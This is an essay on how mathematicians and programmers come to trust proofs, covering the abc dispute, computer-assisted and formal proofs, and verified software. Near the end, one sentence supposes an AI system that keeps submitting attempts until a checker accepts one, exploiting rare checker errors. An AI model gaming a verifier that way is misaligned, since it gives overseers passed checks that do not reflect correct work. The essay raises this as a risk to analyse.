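Peter Scholze had a similar worry at the end of 2020. According to Buzzard, Scholze asked whether a study group in London had gone through the details of a theorem on which his whole new theory with Dustin Clausen depended. It had not, and other mathematicians had given Scholze the same answer. He suspected that he and Clausen might be the only people who had read the proof carefully, and might remain so after refereeing. Scholze challenged people who use proof assistants to check it. Within six months a team using Lean had formalized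 the technical result at its core, and Scholze was much less worried. He is among the most admired mathematicians alive, so the shortage of readers for his most important proof suggests that even famous mathematicians can't count on having their work checked closely.

### The abc conjecture

In the cases so far, experts reached the wrong verdict and later corrected it, but they have not agreed on whether the claimed proof of the abc conjecture is correct.

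The conjecture concerns sums a + b = c of positive whole numbers with no common factor. It relates c to the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c, each counted once. For 5 + 27 = 32, those primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30, slightly less than c. Under the conjecture, c is rarely much larger than the product: for any fixed power greater than 1, such as 1.1, only finitely many sums have a c that exceeds the product raised to that power.

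Shinichi Mochizuki, a number theorist at Kyoto University, posted a claimed proof in 2012. According to Quanta Magazine (2018), the proof is over 500 pages long and extremely hard to read, and it relies on roughly 500 further pages that he had written earlier. The Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad spoke of "a sense of infinite regress". Conferences held to explain the proof did not help most number theorists. According to an account from Wellesley College, Gerd Faltings, who had supervised Mochizuki's doctorate, tried reading some of the papers and gave up, and Mochizuki's reputation made most mathematicians reluctant to discuss the proof on the record.

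Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week with Mochizuki in Kyoto in March 2018, and that September they published a report on what Stix called a "serious, unfixable gap". They object to Corollary 3.12 in the third paper, an inequality from which the rest of the proof follows. Mochizuki derives it by comparing sizes measured in several copies of the real numbers. Scholze and Stix tried to write out how each copy corresponds to the next. This is roughly like converting a sum of money through several currencies and back. If the round trip changes the sum, you can't compare the first amount with the last unless you allow for the discrepancy. In their analysis, allowing for the discrepancy weakens the inequality so much that it becomes trivial. Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified the theory by treating as identical objects that he deliberately keeps distinct.

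Unlike Simpson, Scholze and Stix pointed to a particular step. But their objection depends on a simplified version of the argument, and the two sides disagree about whether the simplification is fair. Anyone who doubted Heawood's objection could have checked it by coloring in the map.

The papers appeared in 2021 in a journal published by Mochizuki's own institute. Mochizuki was the journal's chief editor but took no part in handling them. Buzzard wrote the following year that the mathematical community in general clearly did not accept the proof. Although the papers had passed peer review, most experts had not accepted the proof, and in practice mathematicians followed the experts. Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona later tried to rebuild the argument in a different form, but both Mochizuki and Scholze rejected the attempt.

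Buzzard thought it unreasonable to demand that the dispute be settled with a proof assistant. Skeptics say that the proof of Corollary 3.12 lacks detail, and nobody can begin to formalize a step without that detail in some form. In 2025 Mochizuki himself supported translating the theory into Lean. A complete Lean proof would show that the conjecture is true. A failed attempt would settle much less, since a proof that hasn't passed a sound checker may still be correct, and Mochizuki could answer that the translators had misunderstood him, as he says Scholze and Stix did.

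### Perelman, and a proof with a hundred authors

Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture shows that a difficult, sparsely written proof does not have to end this way. The conjecture is that if every loop in a finite three-dimensional space without edges can shrink to a point, then the space is a three-dimensional sphere, up to stretching and bending. In 2002 and 2003, Perelman posted three papers totaling fewer than 80 pages, which left many details to the reader. He never submitted them to a journal.

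By 2006 three teams had written out Perelman's proof at lengths of roughly 200 to 500 pages. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott, one of the teams, reported some incorrect statements and incomplete arguments, but said Perelman's own methods could correct them all. Perelman had helped by lecturing on the proof in the United States and answering questions. The proof also built on work that other geometers already understood, Richard Hamilton's study of *Ricci flow*, a way of smoothing out the shape of a space. Mochizuki's theory has had defenders too. Ivan Fesenko told Quanta Magazine in 2018 that between 12 and 18 mathematicians who had studied it in depth believed it. Conrad complained that only people close to Mochizuki had vouched for it. Perelman's readers could rebuild his proof in their own words without being close to him, which is much stronger evidence than the same number of endorsements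 would have been.

Some proofs are too large for even a dedicated team to rebuild in a few years. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries, and the classification theorem lists them all. Its original proof takes up more than 10,000 pages in several hundred papers by about a hundred authors, and no single person has checked all of it.

In the early 1980s Daniel Gorenstein, who led the effort to classify the finite simple groups, announced that the classification was complete. One part concerned the *quasithin* groups, a family of relatively small but awkward cases. Geoffrey Mason had written some 800 pages on them but neither finished nor published the manuscript, and specialists gradually realized that this left a serious gap. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it in 2004 with two volumes of more than 1,200 pages. Aschbacher later acknowledged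 that during the 1990s he had often called the classification a theorem while knowing that it was not yet formally one. In 2008 Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon repaired a smaller omission caused by a wrong calculation about one group.

Aschbacher argued in 2005 that a proof of this length is virtually certain to contain an error, but that any single error is almost certainly easy to correct, so the theorem is very probably true. But even if each error is unlikely to be fatal, the combined risk can be large. Suppose the proof has 500 undiscovered errors and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of being fatal. The chance that at least one is fatal is then about 39%. Aschbacher's conclusion therefore requires either that fatal errors be far rarer than this or that there be evidence for the theorem apart from the written proof. Decades of heavy use provide some such evidence,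 since no missing group has turned up. A formalization in 2026 then provided a different kind of check.

Such outside evidence may explain why failed proofs so often have true conclusions. The four color theorem was true, as were the applications of Voevodsky's lemma and the quasithin part of the classification, though Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem was false. Experts rarely believe a result because of one written argument alone, and examples, consequences and analogies may have saved them from more mistakes than refereeing has. An AI-written proof of an unfamiliar claim has less of this protection, since nobody has spent years testing the claim in other ways.

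### A 940-page draft, read in hours

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude, the company's AI model. Hours later Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician and the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted *The Music of the Primes*, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo with a proposed human-written proof of a generalized Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions than Alpöge's result. Vakil's *Hurried Announcement* (2026) describes the draft as "so far looking good". Brian Conrad, who had once complained about the abc papers, had read it closely for months, and Vakil expressed "great faith in Brian's judgement". They had hoped to give Masullo a year at Stanford to polish it.

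An author's reputation affects whether mathematicians read a proof. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, notes that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and that almost all are wrong. Many mathematicians pay them little attention, according to The Aperiodical. Famous mathematicians get a hearing, though they aren't always believed. When Michael Atiyah, a Fields medalist, announced a proof in 2018, many mathematicians had reservations because earlier claims of his had failed, Vice reported. Some filter of this kind is unavoidable because nobody has time to read every claim. But the trust that leads mathematicians to read a paper can also lead them to skim its technical parts, as Voevodsky found.

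About eight hours after posting Masullo's draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems identified "with the assistance of different AI models" (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Some problems were easy to see. APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a heading on page 514 with nothing under it except a footnote reading "Include section." The chapter that should have derived the final result was two pages long and contained theorems without statements, one of which a later chapter cited. Someone who went through the draft with AI tools judged that the first six chapters were largely written out, but that a step combining the contributions of all the primes was missing, and that this step was nearly equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis itself.

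Other reports described mathematical problems in the draft, beyond its unfinished pages. 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026) relays a summary by the mathematician John Baez, in which readers using AI found that one key calculation might be wrong and another inference did not hold. Masullo then said the draft was not fit to submit or circulate, and that he had known it contained many errors. Conrad said it was undergoing major revision.

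Comparing the eight hours with the eleven years it took to find the error in Kempe's proof makes the AI models look better than they should. Kempe's proof was a finished paper with one subtle flaw, while Masullo's was a draft with visible holes that its author had planned to spend a year filling. It is also unclear how many false alarms the models raised or how many real errors they missed. The episode does show that AI can speed up the search for errors without anyone having to trust it, because a mathematician can check a reported error by turning to page 514 or redoing a calculation. If a model reads 940 pages and reports no errors, the mathematician has no particular page or calculation to check.

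## Computer proofs that no person can read through

Anyone with enough time could read all 940 pages of Masullo's draft, and specialists did work through Perelman's papers. But since 1976 mathematicians have had proofs that nobody could read in a lifetime, because a computer carries out much of the argument. A proof is *surveyable* if a person can read all of it and see that it is correct. If trust requires surveyability, the sufficiency premise is false, because a program can accept a proof that no person could survey.

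### How Appel and Haken proved the four color theorem

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the four color theorem in 1976 by repairing Kempe's plan. They supposed that some map needs five colors and considered the smallest such map. A group of neighboring countries, or *configuration*, is *reducible* if every four-coloring of the rest of the map extends to the group, perhaps after some color swaps. The smallest counterexample can't contain a reducible configuration, because four colors would be enough for the smaller map without it, and that coloring would extend to the whole map. A set of configurations is *unavoidable* if every map that could be the smallest counterexample contains at least one of them. Appel and Haken therefore needed an unavoidable set whose members were all reducible.

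*Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) describes a small reducible configuration, a diamond of four countries with five neighbors each, inside a ring of six others. There are 31 ways to color the ring, not counting those that differ only in the names of the colors. Sixteen extend to the diamond directly, and color swaps turn the other 15 into colorings that do. The number of colorings roughly triples with each country added to the ring, reaching 199,291 for a ring of 14, the largest size in Appel and Haken's proof.

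The other half shows that the set is unavoidable by moving numbers called charges around the map. In a map where three countries meet at every corner and every country has at least five neighbors, each country starts with a charge of 6 minus its number of neighbors. By Euler's formula, the charges add up to 12. Suppose that no country with five neighbors touches another such country or one with six. Each five-neighbor country starts with a charge of 1 and gives a fifth of it to each neighbor, ending at 0. A seven-neighbor country starts at −1. At most three of its neighbors can have five neighbors, since no two of those may touch, so it ends at −2/5 or lower. Larger countries also stay negative, and six-neighbor countries stay at 0. No country now has a positive charge, but the total is still 12. This is a contradiction, so every such map has a five-neighbor country that touches another one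 or a six-neighbor country.

Appel and Haken's version needed 487 rules for moving charge. They examined about 10,000 cases of this half of the proof by hand, while computers spent about 1,200 hours testing configurations for reducibility. They estimated that a person working 40 hours a week would have needed about five years to check the computer's output for one of the harder configurations.

Nobody could follow the computer's half of the proof, and few people had followed the other half either. Thomas, in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, quotes Appel and Haken's description of what a reader faced: 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 pages with almost 2,500 more diagrams, and 400 microfiche pages. The most thorough checker Thomas knew of was a student, Ulrich Schmidt, who got through about 40% of the hand-checkable part in a year. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*,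 relay Appel's story that at an early talk on the proof at Berkeley, listeners over forty couldn't believe that a computer proof was correct, while those under forty couldn't believe that 700 pages of hand calculations were correct.

### Tymoczko's argument

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians who accepted this proof had changed what they meant by "proof". Secco and Pereira reconstruct his argument as three premises and a conclusion.

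1. Proofs are traditionally convincing, surveyable and formalizable, which means that someone could in principle write them out as steps in a formal logic.
2. The four color proof is convincing and formalizable, but it is not surveyable, because nobody could verify the computer's calculations in a lifetime.
3. Confidence in those calculations rests on empirical evidence about machines and programs, much like confidence in a laboratory instrument.
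4. Accepting the proof therefore brings experiment into mathematics and changes the concept of proof.

Tymoczko accepted the theorem but held that it was the first one mathematicians knew *a posteriori*, meaning partly from observation. He also held that mathematics could no longer claim a certainty that natural science lacks.

Tymoczko also imagined a community of Martian mathematicians that includes a genius named Simon. Simon first publishes ordinary proofs, then announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow, and the others eventually accept "Simon says" as a step in an argument. Tymoczko thought that "by computer" had the same form, and that only our evidence about computers makes it more respectable. An AI system that announces theorems without certificates is in Simon's position, and people can judge it only by its track record.

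The premise that the proof isn't surveyable is ambiguous. Secco and Pereira point out that Tymoczko sometimes means taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes means checking it step by step. They borrow a distinction between *local* surveyability, being able to check each step, and *global* surveyability, being able to grasp why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. Appel and Haken's proof is globally surveyable, since its plan fits in a few paragraphs, but not locally surveyable. The premise is therefore true in the local sense, but the conclusion also requires that mathematicians had always expected one person to be able to check every step. The classification of finite simple groups suggests that they hadn't, because no single person had checked all of that proof either.

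### Replies to Tymoczko

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. An argument too hard for me to follow can still be a proof in the ordinary sense, and so can one that no mathematician can follow. Teller seems right about the word "proof". But people deciding whether to believe the theorem depend on the checking, which Teller agrees was new. His reply moves the empirical element from the proof to the checking but doesn't remove it.

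Edward Swart had been working on a rival proof of the four-color theorem when Appel and Haken announced theirs. He observed that any proof by cases lists the cases, shows that the list is complete and checks each one. The list may be short enough to check in one's head or too long to check without a computer, but Swart saw no length at which the argument stops being a proof. According to Big Think, he also proposed a category halfway between a conjecture and a theorem, which would suit results that people have checked as well as they can but still somewhat doubt. However, many long proofs by hand would belong there too, and a result would move out of the category whenever someone checked it again. Saying who has checked a result and how would be more informative.

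Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the proof has an empirical element but denied that this was new. Suppose someone adds the numbers from 1 to 100 by making 50 pairs that each total 101, and gets 5,050. To accept the result, they must believe that they made no slip and read their own figures correctly, and those beliefs are empirical too. This is the strongest reply to the claim that computers introduced experiment into mathematics. But the same precautions may not work for people and programs, because a second person who adds up the numbers will probably make different slips, if any, while a second run of a faulty program will usually repeat the fault.

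In a 1998 paper on computer proof, Tyler Burge disputed that relying on a machine makes knowledge a posteriori. People who work through a long deduction rely on memory for the earlier steps, but they don't cite their memory as evidence for the theorem. Burge calls memory "purely preservative" because it keeps the justification available without adding to it. Malmgren, in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, explains that Burge treats the perception involved in learning from other people in the same way, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* notes that he later extended this work to computer-aided proof. On this view, someone who reads a proof on a printout could still know the theorem a priori.

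Even if Burge is right, little follows about how far to trust a particular program. The entitlement he describes lasts only while there is no good reason for doubt, such as a known bug or the knowledge that someone selected an argument because it would be accepted. The logician Dag Prawitz took the opposite view, that theorems proved this way are known only a posteriori, but he thought a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's. The checkability standard depends on whether the report is reliable, which is a separate question from whether the knowledge is a priori.

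Stuart Shanker went further than Tymoczko and concluded that Appel and Haken had only described an experiment and had not proved a theorem. Secco and Pereira answer that the description of a program is also a rule for carrying out the calculation. People can survey the rule even if they can't survey its execution, and anyone who follows it is calculating, not experimenting. This is close to the checkability standard, under which people must understand the checker but not everything it checks. Their answer assumes, though, that the program follows the rule.

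### A second proof, and then a formal one

Appel told doubters that they could write their own program and run it. The history of the problem gave them some reason to. In 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto, who directed a computer center on Long Island, found that the four color theorem would follow if one configuration was reducible in a certain way. Heinrich Heesch recognized the configuration as one he had already listed as reducible in that way. Shimamoto asked for a fresh check anyway, and a 26-hour computation showed that it was not.

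In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check Appel and Haken's proof, soon gave up and wrote their own. It follows the same plan but is much smaller:

| | Appel and Haken | Robertson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations in the unavoidable set | 1,476 | 633 |
| Rules for moving charge | 487 | 32 |

Computers now did the large case analysis in both halves of the proof. Two of Thomas's students each verified one half of the computer work, and a third student, elsewhere, confirmed both halves with his own programs. Thomas conceded that the team had not proved its compiler correct or its hardware infallible. But he argued that different machines and compilers were far less likely to all produce the same wrong answer than a person was to make a mistake checking as many cases.

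That argument is more persuasive about faulty machines than about faulty programs. Georges Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft, notes in *Formal Proof* that running the same code repeatedly can't reveal a programmer's mistake, which is the most common cause of "computer" error. Independent programs are a better test, although their programmers may share a misunderstanding. In 2000 Gonthier used the proof assistant Coq to prove that part of Robertson and colleagues' code was correct. He then had to ask whether he had correctly stated what the code was supposed to do, so he formalized the entire theorem, finishing in 2005.

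Gonthier proved once that a procedure for testing reducibility never wrongly approves a configuration. Coq could then run the procedure on each of the 633 configurations and treat a positive result as a proof, without writing out every case as a logical argument. For one configuration, a two-line proof covers 20 million cases.

In *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, Gonthier estimates that a skeptic has to read only about 200 lines, which define real numbers, maps and colorings. Nobody needs to review the other 60,000 or so for correctness. The result still depends on the processor, the operating system, Coq and a compiler, but Gonthier points out that people constantly test these general-purpose tools on other work. A mistake in Appel and Haken's programs could have gone unnoticed because nobody used those programs for anything else.

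### The Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of balls of equal size fills space more densely than the pyramid used to stack cannonballs, which fills about 74% of it. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. Their argument reduces the problem to a single ball and its near neighbors, and represents the possible arrangements of neighbors as graphs. One computer program lists every graph that a counterexample could have, and other programs show that no real balls could be arranged in any of these ways.

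The proof also needs a large number of inequalities that must each hold at infinitely many points. Computers can prove them with *interval arithmetic*, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose we want to show that x − arctan(x) is positive for every x from 1 to 2. Over that range, arctan(x) rises from about 0.785 to 1.107, so the difference lies between 1 − 1.107 and 2 − 0.785, or about −0.11 and 1.22. These limits don't prove the claim, because they allow negative values. If we cut the range at 1.5, where arctan(x) is about 0.983, the lower limits become 1 − 0.983 = 0.017 for the first half and 1.5 − 1.107 = 0.393 for the second. Both are positive, so the claim holds at every point. The inequalities in Hales's proof have up to six variables and may need a great many such cuts.

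Hales submitted about 250 pages of text and more than three gigabytes of code and data to the *Annals of Mathematics*. The journal appointed twelve referees; most papers get one to three. Much of the reviewing took place in a seminar in Hungary that ran for three years, according to *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. The referees checked many specific assertions and found them essentially correct every time, but they could not check everything. After four years the chief referee, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that he was 99% certain the proof was correct, but said the panel could not completely certify it. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, said "We failed," according to Plus Magazine.

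In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2024) recalls that the referees "became exhausted and quit". The full proof appeared nearly eight years after submission. At about the same time, the editors adopted a policy under which referees might not check the computer part of a proof line by line, but would examine how its authors had guarded against error. Examining those precautions is closer to auditing a laboratory than to reading a proof.

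By then Hales had decided to bypass human referees. In January 2003 he announced a project to produce a formal proof, and an international team completed it in 2014. The project took about 20 work-years and half a million lines of code. Checking the inequalities alone took about 5,000 processor-hours, because the proof assistant HOL Light performed every arithmetic operation as a logical deduction.

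The project confirmed the theorem but not the 1998 proof. Hales had rewritten the argument around a new way of dividing up space, so Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, say they cannot vouch for the original text or its code. The team corrected hundreds of small errors, the most significant of which was in the hardest estimate of the original proof. They also found a bug in the program that listed the graphs. It had done no harm in 1998, but it caused an early draft of the revised proof to miss two graphs. Fejes Tóth's confidence in the result was well placed, but it's hard to see how anyone could have known that without the formal proof.

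One step in the formal proof still depends on a human reader. The team classified the graphs in Isabelle, a different proof assistant, and someone translated the resulting theorem by hand into HOL Light, where it is used as an assumption. Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the project. The programs can check their own parts of the proof but not that the two statements mean the same thing.

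A standard that took 20 work-years to apply to one theorem would be of limited use, but the time required has fallen quickly. Hales reports that in 2026 an AI system at Anthropic produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

### Two hundred terabytes

A 2016 result separates checking from understanding more completely than either of these. A *Pythagorean triple* is a set of whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5². Ronald Graham had offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether all the positive whole numbers can be colored red or blue so that no triple is entirely one color. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that they can't. Such a coloring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not once 7,825 is included.

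The claim about 7,824 has a short certificate, since Heule and colleagues could publish a coloring. For 7,825 they had to rule out all of the more than 10²³⁰⁰ possible colorings. They divided the problem into about a million parts and ran a search program on 800 processors for two days. The program recorded its reasoning in a file of about 200 terabytes. Someone reading 3,000 characters a minute without a break would need more than 120,000 years to finish it.

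Each step is easy to check. Suppose a line in the file says that 3 and 4 can't both be blue while 12 and 13 are both red. To check it, a program colors 3 and 4 blue and 12 and 13 red. The triple 3, 4, 5 then forces 5 to be red, which makes the triple 5, 12, 13 entirely red. That isn't allowed, so the line is correct and later steps may use it. The checker repeats this test on other lines until it reaches a contradiction that doesn't depend on any assumptions about colors. It needs no information about how the search program chose its steps. In 2017 Luís Cruz-Filipe, João Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp checked the result again with a program that they had proved correct in Coq.

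Nothing in the file explains why coloring becomes impossible at 7,825. That number is the largest member of seven triples, so the theorem implies that in every valid coloring of the numbers up to 7,824, at least one of those triples has its two smaller numbers both red and at least one other has them both blue. The proof gives no reason for this odd fact except that every alternative fails. Its only plan is to try everything, whereas Appel and Haken's proof has a plan that a person can grasp, and that plan explains why a finite search settles a question about infinitely many maps.

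### What happened to the objection

Gonthier and Hales answered doubts about unreadable calculations with formal proofs that nobody reads in full either. People can, however, read the code of a small checker and the definitions in the theorem. Anyone who still doubts the four color theorem or the Kepler conjecture now has to suspect the checker, the machine it runs on or the wording of the statement. There is much less to examine in these than in 1,200 hours of computing, and people can examine them without knowing how the proof works. The fact that nobody can read a proof in full has therefore become a weak reason to doubt that the theorem is true.

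The complaint that such proofs explain nothing has held up better. Pierre Deligne, who checked Voevodsky's lectures line by line, said while Hales's paper was under review that he believes a proof if he understands it. Formalizing a proof can help people understand it. Gonthier had to spell out every step of the four color proof and was surprised to find new mathematics, including a new criterion for when a network can be drawn in the plane. But he found it by doing the work himself over several years. If an AI system writes the formal proof in 11 days, the checker's verdict is just as reliable, but perhaps nobody has learned anything from the process.

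## The dispute over proof as a social process

Gonthier and Hales used formal proofs to settle doubts about calculations that nobody could read. Decades earlier, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) had argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that formal proofs could not provide this kind of confidence. They thought that people come to believe a theorem by reading its proof, talking about it and using it, and that nobody would treat a long formal proof that way. They were criticizing *program verification*, which means proving that a program meets its *specification*, a precise description of what it should do. If they were right, the sufficiency premise is also doubtful, because a checker's acceptance could not replace a community of readers.

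### The argument

In an earlier version of the paper, presented at a conference in 1977, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis listed seven things that happen to a theorem on its way to acceptance. Other people read it; referee, publish and review it; discuss it; put it in their own words; generalize it; use it; and connect it with other theorems. One of their examples is forcing, a technique that Paul Cohen invented to show that certain statements can't be proved from the usual axioms of set theory. Very few logicians believed Cohen's proofs in 1964. Others then restated the idea in algebraic terms and found new uses for it, and by 1976 graduate students were learning it as a standard tool.

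The 1979 paper applies this picture to programs. The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Mathematicians come to trust theorems because people read, retell, reuse and generalize the proofs.
2. Verifications of programs are too long and dull for anyone to do this.
3. The specifications of real programs are about as complicated as the programs, so a proof that the two agree is weak evidence that the program does what people want.
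4. Formal verification therefore can't earn the trust that proofs earn.

The paper illustrates the second premise with a hypothetical programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and returns to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED." It illustrates the third with the payroll of the French national railroad, which had more than 3,000 pay rates.

The conclusion follows from these premises only if nothing except this social process can produce the same trust, and the best replies attack that assumption.

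### Whether someone has to read the proof

The first premise is a mostly accurate description of mathematics in the 1970s. But a story told by De Millo and colleagues shows how badly the process can work. An American and a Japanese group of topologists had published contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and although each group had every reason to find a mistake in the other's work, neither could. A third group then obtained the American answer. De Millo and colleagues concluded that a proof by itself adds little confidence. But these proofs depended on complex symbolic and numerical calculation, where a proof checker has its greatest advantage over human readers.

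In November 1979 Communications of the ACM, which had published the paper, printed a collection of letters about it titled *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. Several readers were delighted, but the computer scientist Leslie Lamport objected that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, so its correctness should not be "decided by a general election." Lamport was right about correctness, but De Millo and colleagues were explaining why people feel confident in a theorem, and a theorem can follow from the axioms without anyone having good reason to believe it.

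Lamport asked only that programmers meet the ordinary standards by which mathematicians convince one another, which is close to what the paper recommended. The journal had just issued rules for submitting programs that covered indentation and comments but did not require any argument that the program was correct. In a later note on this *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport complained that the journal had presented his plea to change its rules as a rebuttal of the paper. He also thought the paper had contrasted a sensible engineering approach with a view that only the most naive supporters of verification held.

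W. D. Maurer of George Washington University wrote the most detailed reply. Maurer pointed out that people had once translated programs into machine code by hand, and compilers now did it for them. Programmers trust compilers without reading their output, and a verifier could earn the same kind of trust. This is a strong reply to the assumption that someone has to read the proof, because every programmer already relied on long texts that nobody reads. But it doesn't explain why programmers trust compilers. Presumably they do because many people have used the same compiler and reported its faults, which is itself a social process, although it checks the compiler rather than each piece of output.

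Maurer also argued that people do get excited about verifications, and described helping a colleague with a short program that sorts 100 numbers. The program compares two neighboring numbers at a time. If they are in order, it moves one place forward. If not, it swaps them and moves one place back, or forward if it is already at the start. Because the program can move backward, it is not obvious that it ever stops. Maurer had driven a mile down the interstate before realizing how to show that it does, and turned the car around to tell the colleague.

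The solution uses U, the number of pairs anywhere in the list that are out of order, and I, the program's position. The quantity 2U − I + 99 gets smaller at every step:

| Step | Change in U | Change in I | Change in 2U − I + 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap, move forward | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Swap, move back | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Swap at the start, move forward | −1 | +1 | −3 |

The quantity is a whole number that can't fall below zero while the program is running, so the program must stop.

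De Millo and colleagues replied that the story supported their view. An eleven-line sorting program is compact and interesting, and they doubted that Maurer would think as hard about a report writer inside an accounting package. They were right, and the second premise holds for nearly all sizable formal proofs. The 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem illustrates it much better than anything available in 1979.

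They also argued, less convincingly, that formal proofs would be impossibly long. They cited a calculation that a computer able to decide every statement of up to a thousand bits in a simple formal theory would have to fill the observable universe. But deciding every such statement is far harder than checking one supplied proof. Maurer estimated that formalizing an ordinary proof makes it ten to a hundred times longer, if the formal proof can cite known results. *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) makes the same point about proof assistants, which check a proof that cites a theorem without unpacking that theorem into axioms. By then people had formalized the four color theorem and the prime number theorem, so the argument from length had already failed for some substantial mathematics.

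### What happened when people verified software

The 1979 paper objected that nobody had verified even one working system, such as a program that prints real checks. Maurer conceded this and offered to verify a two-page check-writing program for about $10,000, though he admitted it wouldn't be worth the money. Thirty years later, Asperti and colleagues could point to verified hardware, compilers and parts of operating systems, and judged that events had "largely refuted" the paper's predictions. These systems show that verification is possible, but not whether it makes software more reliable, which researchers have tested separately.

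The best comparison is with compilers, which Maurer had held up as trustworthy. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. Csmith avoids constructions whose meaning the language leaves open, so the code from every correct compiler should print the same result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

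One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had used the proof assistant Coq to prove that its central stages preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found six bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code, all in an early stage that the proof didn't cover. One involved the comparison −1 ≤ (1 && x), which is always true because the expression in parentheses is always 0 or 1. CompCert produced code that treated the comparison as false. Two other bugs came from a description of the PowerPC processor that omitted the limit on how large a number can fit in a certain instruction. As a result, CompCert could generate an instruction that didn't exist, though the next program in the chain caught the mistake.

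Yang and colleagues used about six years of processor time to look for wrong-code bugs in CompCert's verified middle stages and found none, while every other compiler they tested had some in its middle stages. Csmith didn't generate programs with floating-point numbers, recursion or several other features, so it left parts of the language untested. Even so, the proofs probably explain much of the difference between CompCert and the other compilers. The others had far more users, in some cases for decades, yet their bugs had survived.

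seL4 is a verified operating system kernel, the part of an operating system that controls access to the hardware (it has nothing to do with the kernel of a proof assistant). Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, proved that its 8,700 lines of C match an abstract specification. They assumed that the compiler, 600 lines of assembly code, the startup code and the hardware were correct. Later proofs removed the need to trust the compiler, according to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, but people still review the assembly code, the startup code and some memory-management code by hand. The seL4 project describes its list of assumptions as the place where manual scrutiny can focus. A list like this also tells buyers how far a proof extends, which was at issue in an earlier dispute over the VIPER microprocessor.

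Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, went looking for bugs in software of this kind. A distributed system runs on several computers that must stay consistent even if some of them fail or messages get lost. The researchers read the code and documentation of three verified systems and tested them with disrupted networks and file systems. They found 16 bugs:

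| Where the bug was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Code linking the verified part to its surroundings | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |

Verdi's server, for example, was written to receive each client request all at once. When a request arrived in two pieces, the server crashed while interpreting the first. In Chapar, if the network delivered an old message twice, the server applied it again and overwrote newer data. The proofs were valid, but they depended on false assumptions about the network.

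The researchers searched for more than eight months and specifically tried to find errors in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. They found none, whereas mature unverified systems have many known protocol bugs. Three research prototypes are a small sample, and the researchers could have missed bugs, but the results fit those from CompCert. In both studies, the proofs seem to have eliminated a class of errors that ordinary development doesn't, and the remaining bugs were in code and assumptions that the proofs didn't cover.

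### Reliable software without proof

Nearly all software in use has never been formally proved correct, yet much of it works well. Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, tried to explain this in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996). He cites an analysis that found several thousand deaths reliably attributable to dependence on computers, only about ten of them explained by software errors. Hoare credited design reviews, systematic testing, fixing errors that users reported, and deliberate redundancy. Formal proof had a small direct role, although research on it had taught programmers better ways to organize their code.

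This supports De Millo and colleagues, who had urged programmers to learn from engineers and aim for reliability rather than perfection. It also shows that programs do have a social process, which works through reviews and use and doesn't require anyone to enjoy reading the code.

But Hoare's account of why debugging works suggests a limit. He compared errors to two kinds of mosquito, one that bites at once and one that hardly ever bites. Users soon run into the first kind, and programmers remove it. The second kind can remain in enormous numbers. If users report a hundred new errors a year, and each would turn up only about once in 5,000 years, the program has around half a million of them. Ordinary users can tolerate this because they use software in much the same ways every day. But someone who searches for unusual inputs can't be expected to avoid the rare errors, and neither can an AI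 system that keeps submitting attempts until a checker accepts one. A good record with ordinary users is therefore weaker evidence that a checker is reliable than that a telephone exchange is.

### What survives about specifications

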